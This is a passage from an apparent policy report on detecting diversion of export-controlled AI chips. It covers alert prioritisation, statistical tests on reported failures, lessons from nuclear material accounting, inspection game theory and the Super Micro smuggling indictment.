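These figures depend heavily on the number of sites. Seventy inspections a month add up to 420 in six months. If a million chips were spread evenly over 140 sites, that many random visits would reach any given site with about 95% probability. With 1,000 sites, the probability would be only about 34%. Inspectors must also notice that chips are missing, which they may not do if a company has filled its racks with dummies or borrowed chips.

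An auditor that the importer chooses and pays also has a reason to find nothing wrong. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year field experiment that tested a remedy in pollution inspections in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked part of their work. These auditors were 80% less likely than those under the usual system to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories they audited cut their pollution. Export auditors could work under the same rules, though BIS would have to give up some of the competition that Grunewald hopes will lower costs.

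### Which alert to work on first

Ranking alerts by probability alone would put many small cases ahead of a few large ones. A better measure is the diverted computing power that an hour of work can be expected to find:

value per hour = probability of diversion × computing power ÷ hours of work

This version assumes that the work would expose any diversion. If a step often misses diversion, the analyst should also multiply by the chance that the step would catch it. The cases in the table are invented, and their computing power is measured in H100s, with a Blackwell chip counted as 2.5 H100s.

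| Alert | H100s | Probability | Hours | Expected H100s per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole site silent a week after a reported power cut | 2,000 | 2% | 8 | 5 |
| Year-old reseller's server | 8 | 86% | 10 | 0.7 |
| 50 Blackwell chips at a remote campus | 125 | 20% | 40 | 0.6 |
| Cloud company's server with a repair ticket | 8 | 0.4% | 0.5 | 0.06 |

The silent site ranks first, even though its silence probably has an innocent explanation, because one video call could rule out the loss of 2,000 chips. The reseller's server might rank higher if the reseller has other orders pending, since stopping those could matter more than finding eight GPUs. Before ranking alerts, analysts should also add them up for each customer and shipper.

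The choice of measure can also affect who gets investigated. Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2023) estimated in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers, although it didn't use race to choose returns. Much of the gap was among people claiming a tax credit for low-income workers. In simulations for that group, choosing returns to minimize the number of audits that found nothing tended to increase the audit rate of Black taxpayers, but choosing them to maximize the unreported tax found did not. An export agency that judged its analysts by the share of alerts they confirmed could similarly push them toward small firms whose violations are easy to prove.

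### How well targeting works

The closest evidence from export inspections comes from cases that people chose by hand. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (2026) examined 676 end-use checks that BIS made in fiscal years 2022 and 2023 to find goods at risk of reaching Russia or Belarus. In 38 of them (6%), officers found signs of a violation. In another 94 (14%), they couldn't complete the check, for example because they couldn't find the company. BIS told the auditors that the checks were effective, citing this combined rate of almost 20%.

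To support that conclusion, BIS would have needed to know how often random checks of similar exports go wrong, and it didn't. If that rate was 5%, the specialists' choices were about four times better than chance, but if it was also 20%, their choices added nothing. An incomplete check also doesn't prove diversion.

The selection methods were also inconsistent. The inspector general's staff interviewed the eight specialists who chose the checks. One looked at transactions from the past 12 months, while another went back five years. None carried out a risk assessment, and most didn't indicate that they used the agency's own targeting guidelines. A senior BIS official compared the manual searches to "finding a needle in a haystack". The results therefore don't show whether risk scoring works for exports.

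*Active Learning for Human-in-the-Loop Customs Inspection*, by Sundong Kim and colleagues, offers a more direct test. It used several years of import records from three countries to simulate a system that chose goods for inspection and learned from the results. Inspecting only the most suspicious goods brought in more revenue at first. A mixed strategy, which also inspected goods the system was uncertain about, eventually did better because the system kept learning as fraud patterns changed.

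### Feedback loops and country bias

A risk score based only on past inspections can reinforce its own errors. Suppose 2% of chips are diverted in each of two countries, and an agency checks 900 chips in the first and 100 in the second. It finds 18 diverted chips in the first country and two in the second. If it assigns next year's checks in proportion to the diverted chips it found, the first country will again get 90% of them. The imbalance could last indefinitely, even though the countries are equally risky.

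Dividing the number of cases by the number of checks would fix this example only if the agency had chosen the checks at random. But most known chip cases come from indictments and journalism, as Epoch AI notes. A model trained on those cases would learn to recognize large orders by obscure companies in Southeast Asia. It might miss the purchases that Kondi found in Chinese procurement records. Universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million, as parts of larger contracts.

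Poor records would make the problem worse. In the May audit, the inspector general's staff closely examined 157 checks and found that 111 had shipping records or other evidence missing from BIS's case system. BIS added some companies to its internal watch list nearly two years after an incomplete check and never added others. A model trained on those records would treat the companies left off the list as clean.

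Malaysia shows how country bias could arise. In February 2025 its trade minister rejected claims that the country was a channel for smuggled Nvidia chips and said that it followed its own export control law, according to WorldECR's *Malaysia denies chip smuggling claims, reaffirms export control commitments* (2025). The government's denial is not strong evidence, and the indictments and trade data justify higher prior odds for some Malaysian customers. But a score could easily count the same suspicion several times. If the country, the shipping route, the gap in trade records and the new US license requirement each multiplied the odds by 3, an honest Malaysian company would start with odds 81 times those of a similar company elsewhere.

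The ranking of an alert should therefore count the country only once, and give it less weight as better information becomes available. If an auditor has recently seen a company's chips running in Johor, the average risk for Malaysia adds little information. BIS could also measure how often it investigates innocent companies in each country, which would show whether the extra scrutiny was in proportion to the risk. Putting too much weight on one country would help smugglers, who could send their chips through another.

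### Random checks of low-scored alerts

Random checks are the best protection against these errors. The IRS audits a random sample of tax returns for this reason and uses the results to update the formula that scores the rest. BIS could likewise reserve about a tenth of its follow-up time for randomly chosen alerts that would otherwise be closed or left at the bottom of the list.

Even a small sample of low-scored alerts can reveal a serious flaw in the scoring. If BIS checks 300 of them at random and finds no diversion, it can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of low-scored alerts involve diversion. If it finds six diversions, the rate is probably close to 2%, which would mean about 200 missed cases among 10,000 low-scored alerts. At $1,000 per video walkthrough, the sample would cost $300,000. Detecting much rarer diversions would require a larger sample, as with the rechecks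 of closed alerts described earlier.

Analysts should choose the sample at random instead of picking alerts that seem interesting, and should investigate each one as thoroughly as a high-scored alert. Alerts from large sites should have a higher chance of selection, since a mistake there would matter more. Analysts should also record each alert's chance of selection, so that they can give extra weight to the types they sampled less often. Random selection also means that a smuggler can't rely on imitating a low-risk customer.

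### BIS's own data tools

BIS is far from having such a system. According to the Heritage Foundation's *The $122 Million That Can Protect America's Technological Edge*, the agency depends on computer systems developed in 2006 and 2008. Its fiscal year 2025 budget request included money for AI tools and automatic alerts. In May 2026, the inspector general found that BIS's systems still couldn't select checks using risk-based alerts or merge data from several sources.

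Borman, a former senior official at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) who left in early 2025, said there had been a "significant step up" in the use of advanced data analytics during the Biden administration, though he also wanted better tools (Export Compliance Daily, 2025). The BIS *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal year 2025 reports 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries, but its main text doesn't describe any tool for choosing them.

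In February 2026, the head of export enforcement named "advanced analytics" as a priority in testimony to a House subcommittee, alongside hiring, training and international partnerships (Peters, *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement*, 2026). The next month, BIS turned down the inspector general's recommendation to study the cost of automated tools, saying that work on them was already under way, "pending available funding". In a letter published in May, Senator Jim Banks called BIS's core technology "antiquated" and asked about its plans to use commercial software and data (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Senator Banks Urges BIS to Modernize Technology to Strengthen Export Control Enforcement*, 2026).

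The 2027 budget request puts much more emphasis on staff. Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*, told Congress in July that enforcement staff had more cases and leads than they could handle, and asked to expand the enforcement unit from 299 positions to 669. His prepared testimony doesn't mention data tools. The request includes 290 more enforcement agents and 57 positions for generating leads and prosecuting cases, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. More agents could clear more alerts, but they would still need a way to decide which to take first.

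Even a basic reminder function would help. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) examined 642 checks on goods already shipped to China and Hong Kong between fiscal years 2020 and 2024. It found 99 still open, including 23 that nobody had carried out. Managers didn't know until the auditors told them, partly because the case system can't notify staff about overdue checks. BIS has no plans to add reminders, because it intends to overhaul all of its information technology. Until it does, an alert like the reseller's could score 86% and still go unanswered for a year.

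## Diversion kept within the expected rate of false alarms

An agency can't investigate every broken chip, so it has to accept some number of losses as normal. However low it sets that number, a smuggler who takes fewer chips will look like an owner with ordinary losses.

### How much one site could hide

Suppose a site has 20,000 chips and staff replace 0.45% of them a year, the rate measured on the Delta supercomputer. The expected number of replacements is 90 a year. If failures are independent, the standard deviation, which measures how much this number varies by chance, is about the square root of 90, or 9.5.

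If an owner sold 15 working chips and reported them as failures, the site's total for the year would be about 105 failures. That is only 1.6 standard deviations above the average, and an honest site would report 105 or more in about one year out of 15.

Detection theory, the statistics of telling a signal from noise, describes the resulting trade-off. A lower alarm limit catches more thefts but flags more honest sites:

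| Reported failures that trigger an alarm | Honest sites flagged each year | Chance of catching 15 stolen chips | Chance of catching 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16% | 72% | 99% |
| 110 | 2% | 31% | 87% |
| 120 | 0.1% | 7% | 51% |

### Pooling many sites

If 100 such sites each lose 15 chips to smugglers, they report 10,500 failures in total instead of the expected 9,000. The standard deviation of the total is the square root of 9,000, or about 95, so the excess of 1,500 is almost 16 standard deviations and would practically never occur by chance.

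Pooling works because the excess from stolen chips grows faster than the noise. With 100 times as many sites, the excess is 100 times as large, but the standard deviation is only ten times as large, because sites with fewer false alarms than expected partly offset those with more.

Whether pooling reveals diversion depends on which sites are pooled. If only ten of the 100 sites lose chips, the total excess is 150, or 1.6 standard deviations, which doesn't look unusual. But if those ten sites use the same repair company and the agency pools them separately, the same excess is five standard deviations. It therefore makes sense to total failures by repair company, distributor and owner as well as by country.

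Clustered failures weaken the result. If every failure took out a whole server of eight GPUs, the standard deviation for the 100 sites would be about 268, and the excess would be 5.6 standard deviations, which is still strong evidence. A cause that affects all the sites at once weakens it more. If bad production batches or hot summers typically push every site's failure rate up or down by 10%, the expected total moves by 900 chips, and the excess is only about 1.7 standard deviations. Adding more sites wouldn't help, because their failure rates would all move together.

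The agency also has to know the normal failure rate. The 10,500 reported failures amount to 0.525% of 2 million chips, which is well within the uncertainty around Delta's rate. Without other data, the agency couldn't tell whether smugglers had taken 1,500 chips or chips had failed a little more often than on Delta.

A better baseline would be fairly easy to get. It would need about 324 replacements for an excess of one-sixth to be three times the baseline's statistical error. At Delta's rate, 72,000 chips would have that many replacements in a year. Nvidia or a large cloud company could count replacements at undisputed sites, though the result would apply only to similar chips under similar loads.

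### Missing plutonium

Nuclear regulators have dealt with this problem for decades. A reprocessing plant extracts plutonium from spent fuel and handles it as solutions, powders and waste, which nobody can measure exactly. The operator regularly compares the amount of plutonium its records show with the amount it measures. The difference is called material unaccounted for, or the inventory difference.

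Sellafield, in northwest England, has reported some large inventory differences. According to *Inventory differences at UK civil nuclear sites in 2016/17*, from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), Sellafield measured 38.2 kg less plutonium that year than its records showed. Later editions give apparent losses of 38.5 kg for 2018/19, 2.1 kg for 2019/20, 2.9 kg for 2021/22 and 25.2 kg for 2022/23, and an apparent gain of 1.1 kg for 2024/25. The net apparent loss over these six years was about 106 kg. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) treats 8 kg of plutonium as roughly enough for a nuclear weapon.

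The 2016/17 release says that the figures "show no evidence of a leak, diversion or theft" and attributes such differences mainly to measurement uncertainty. ONR's *Nuclear Materials Balance* calls the difference "one amongst several indicators" and mentions other protections, such as restricted access and detectors that scan people leaving the plant. Those protections matter because an accounting gap of 38 kg can't rule out a theft of 8 kg.

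Random errors tend to cancel out over the years. According to figures a minister gave the UK Parliament, Britain's yearly plutonium differences from 1982–83 to 1990–91 ranged from a gain of 9.1 kg to a loss of 11.5 kg, and added up to a gain of only 9 kg. Five of the six recent Sellafield figures are losses, which suggests a lasting cause, such as a biased instrument or plutonium collecting in equipment, though a slow theft would produce the same pattern.

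The Japan Times' *Plutonium extracted from spent fuel is 206 kg short* (2003) reported that Japan's Tokai reprocessing plant had accumulated a 206 kg plutonium shortfall since opening in 1977, an average of about 8 kg a year. Two months later, the government blamed a calculation error for much of the gap and reduced it to 59 kg, compared with 6.9 tons extracted (The Japan Times' *Tokai plutonium removal figures revised*, 2003). The IAEA said it was still confident that nobody had diverted any plutonium, and that it was helping the plant improve its measurements (UN News' *Nuclear material in Japan incorrectly measured in past, IAEA confirms*).

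Nuclear Monitor's *PU no longer unaccounted for?* (1994), from an anti-nuclear newsletter, attributed another shortfall at Tokai, of about 70 kg, to plutonium dust that had collected in 17 glove boxes, the sealed cabinets in which workers handle the material. Both explanations were innocent, but the authorities gave them only after the shortfalls had reached many times the amount needed for a weapon.

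Chip registries have one advantage over plutonium accounts because anyone can count chips exactly, so the uncertainty is about why a chip is missing.

### Adding up small losses

Safeguards experts distinguish abrupt diversion, in which someone takes a large amount at once, from protracted diversion, in which someone takes a little at a time. A yearly limit is better at catching the abrupt kind. For slow losses, statisticians use cumulative tests, which carry each year's excess forward. The best known is the cumulative-sum test, which E. S. Page published in 1954 for factory quality control. For the site with 20,000 chips, it could work like this:

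running total = last year's total + this year's failures − 97.5

If the result is negative, the total resets to zero, so a few years with few failures can't offset a later theft. The 97.5 is halfway between the 90 failures at an honest site and the 105 at a site that also loses 15 chips to theft.

Suppose the site reports 97, 109, 104, 108 and 107 failures over five years. None of these reaches 110, but the running total is 0, 11.5, 18, 28.5 and then 38. If the alarm limit is 30, the site triggers an alarm in the fifth year.

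A limit of 30 on the running total and a limit of 120 on a single year would each flag an honest site less than once in 500 years, assuming independent failures and a known rate. If an owner stole 15 chips a year, the running total would flag the site in just under five years on average, compared with about 15 years for the yearly limit. The yearly limit is better for a sudden theft of 30 chips, which it would detect 51% of the time, compared with 21% for a running total that starts at zero. An agency should therefore use both limits.

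An alarm from either test only starts an investigation. In 2024/25, for example, the uranium enrichment site at Capenhurst had an apparent loss of 5.6 tonnes of uranium, more than measurement error would normally explain. According to ONR, an investigation accounted for all the relevant material and traced the discrepancy to operating procedures, which the site has since tightened.

### Why inspectors should be unpredictable

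These tests assume that losses follow a fixed pattern, but a smuggler can adapt to the inspector. Rudolf Avenhaus and others developed a branch of game theory called inspection games for arms control and nuclear safeguards. It assumes that each side plans around what the other might do.

Suppose an owner has a large site, A, and a small one, B, and an inspector has time to visit only one. The owner could steal 300 chips from A or 100 from B. If the inspector visits the site where chips are missing, the owner loses future orders worth 200 chips. The table shows the owner's gain or loss in chips.

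| | Inspector visits A | Inspector visits B |
|---|---|---|
| Owner steals from A | −200 | +300 |
| Owner steals from B | +100 | −200 |

An inspector who always visits A, the larger site, lets the owner take 100 chips from B every time. If the inspector instead chooses at random and visits A with a probability of 62.5%, the owner loses 12.5 chips on average by stealing from either site, so his best choice is not to steal. This requires no extra visits, and it works even if the owner knows the probabilities, as long as he can't predict the next visit.

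The result depends on inspectors noticing thefts at the sites they visit. If they miss half of them, no choice of probabilities deters the owner. Even the best choice, an 87.5% chance of visiting A, leaves him with an average gain of about 81 chips. Improving the inspections would then help more than changing the schedule.

### The Super Micro case

The case against three men affiliated with Super Micro suggests how someone could fake an innocent explanation on a large scale. The US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* announced the March 2026 indictment of Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of the company; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker. Prosecutors allege that the men had a Southeast Asian company buy about $2.5 billion worth of servers,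 supposedly for its own use, and that servers then went to China in unmarked boxes.

The alleged diversions were far too large to pass as breakdowns. At about $30,000 a chip, the $510 million worth of servers that allegedly reached China within a few weeks in 2025 would have contained around 17,000 chips. Disguising them as breakdowns, at 15 per site, would have required more than 1,100 sites.

The buyer was supposedly keeping its servers in warehouses. According to the indictment, the defendants and others staged thousands of dummy servers there to deceive Super Micro's compliance staff, including for an audit in August 2025. They allegedly reused some of the dummies for a Commerce Department inspection that December, and surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker preparing them. Storage is a convenient cover story because nobody expects a boxed chip to respond to a location check.

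*How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) also summarizes the indictment's allegations that Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases, which made it seem that the buyer had enough data center space. An analyst might have treated the lease, the audit and the warehouse count as three independent reasons to believe the buyer. If the allegations are true, the same group was behind all three, so their agreement proved very little.

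Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). He is due to be sentenced in September 2027, according to *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026). Liaw has pleaded not guilty. The court moved his trial from November 2026 to March 2027, according to Fortune (2026). Chang had not appeared in court by October 2026. Sun's plea doesn't establish what the others did, and no jury has yet heard the evidence. Super Micro is not a defendant, and says that its current senior leaders didn't know about the scheme.

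On December 8, 2026, prosecutors announced charges against another man, Shuwei "Sam" Shao. The US Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) alleges that the defendants diverted servers partly on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers. The new charges are a good reason to ask whether anyone switched on Megaspeed's servers to rule out dummies, though the charges don't prove that Nvidia's count of the company's chips was wrong.

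### Checking the explanations

The most useful safeguard is to match each reported failure to a chip returned to the maker. If the site with 20,000 chips reports 105 failures and the maker has received only 90 of those chips, 15 are unaccounted for, whatever the normal failure rate. If honest owners did not return 2% of their broken chips, for example because couriers lost them, the site would have about two unmatched failures a year, and another 15 would be obvious.

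Matching requires the maker to examine the chip itself, because a label can come from another chip and a dead chip may be unable to prove its identity. It also requires independent repair firms to report what they receive. For security reasons, some owners don't let hardware leave the building, so an auditor would have to examine their failed chips on site.

Owners should also have to keep each failed chip in sealed storage for a set period, perhaps 90 days, or until the maker collects it. Otherwise, an owner whose explanation was questioned could say that a recycler had already destroyed the chip.

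Random audits can then test explanations the agency has already accepted. If 15 of a site's 105 reported failures are false, an auditor who asks to see ten of the chips at random has an 80% chance of picking at least one that is missing. With 20 chips, the chance is 97%. The yearly limit of 110 would have caught the same theft only 31% of the time. Owners can't be allowed to choose which chips to show, and the auditor must be able to recognize a fake. If auditors recognize only half of the false claims, checking ten chips exposes at least one about 52% of the time.

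Audits can also resolve the uncertainty about the failure rate. Suppose the agency sees 1,500 more failures than expected across 100 sites and checks for one chip reported as failed at each site. If the chips are less reliable than expected, nearly all 100 will be there. If smugglers took the extra chips, about 14 will be missing.

Britain's nuclear regulator makes a comparable check of paperwork. In a Sellafield inspection that ONR (2026) rated "green", its inspectors looked for evidence that the plant's declared differences had a sound statistical basis and matched its operating and accounting records. Chip auditors would also need to see the chip itself, because the Super Micro scheme allegedly involved false records.

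Avellar and Grunewald argue that random requests to return working chips would be a small burden, because data centers already swap out faulty ones. Ten requests a year would add about 11% to the 90 swaps at the example site. A request for a chip that has already failed would be even easier to meet, since no working chip has to go offline.

The agency should also keep its alarm limits secret. An owner who knows that the limit is 110 can divert chips until the count reaches it, while one who thinks it might be between 100 and 120 risks crossing it with each extra chip. Only these statistical limits should be secret, not the deadline for explaining a silent chip. Secrecy is the weakest of these safeguards, since an employee could leak the number and a patient smuggler could stay well below any plausible limit.

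The table estimates the time and money each safeguard would take at an honest site with 20,000 chips. The estimates assume half an hour to store each failed chip, 15 minutes and $100 to return it, four hours for each audited explanation, and 40 hours for a review after an alarm.

| Safeguard | Yearly cost to the site | Other drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed storage for 90 days | 45 hours | About 22 failed chips in storage at a time, and slower warranty claims |
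| Matching with the maker's returns | 23 hours and $9,000 | Customs paperwork, and the maker learns how often the site's chips fail |
| Ten random audits | 40 hours | Visitors or video calls at short notice |
| Unpublished limit of 110 | 2% chance of a 40-hour review | The owner can't predict a review or easily contest it |

The total is a little over 100 hours a year, for chips that cost about $600 million. A small company with one server of eight GPUs, however, can expect a permanent failure about once in 28 years, so a storage and returns system would make little sense for it. BIS could instead ask the company to show the broken chip when a failure happens, and could pool its failures with those of the same reseller's other customers.
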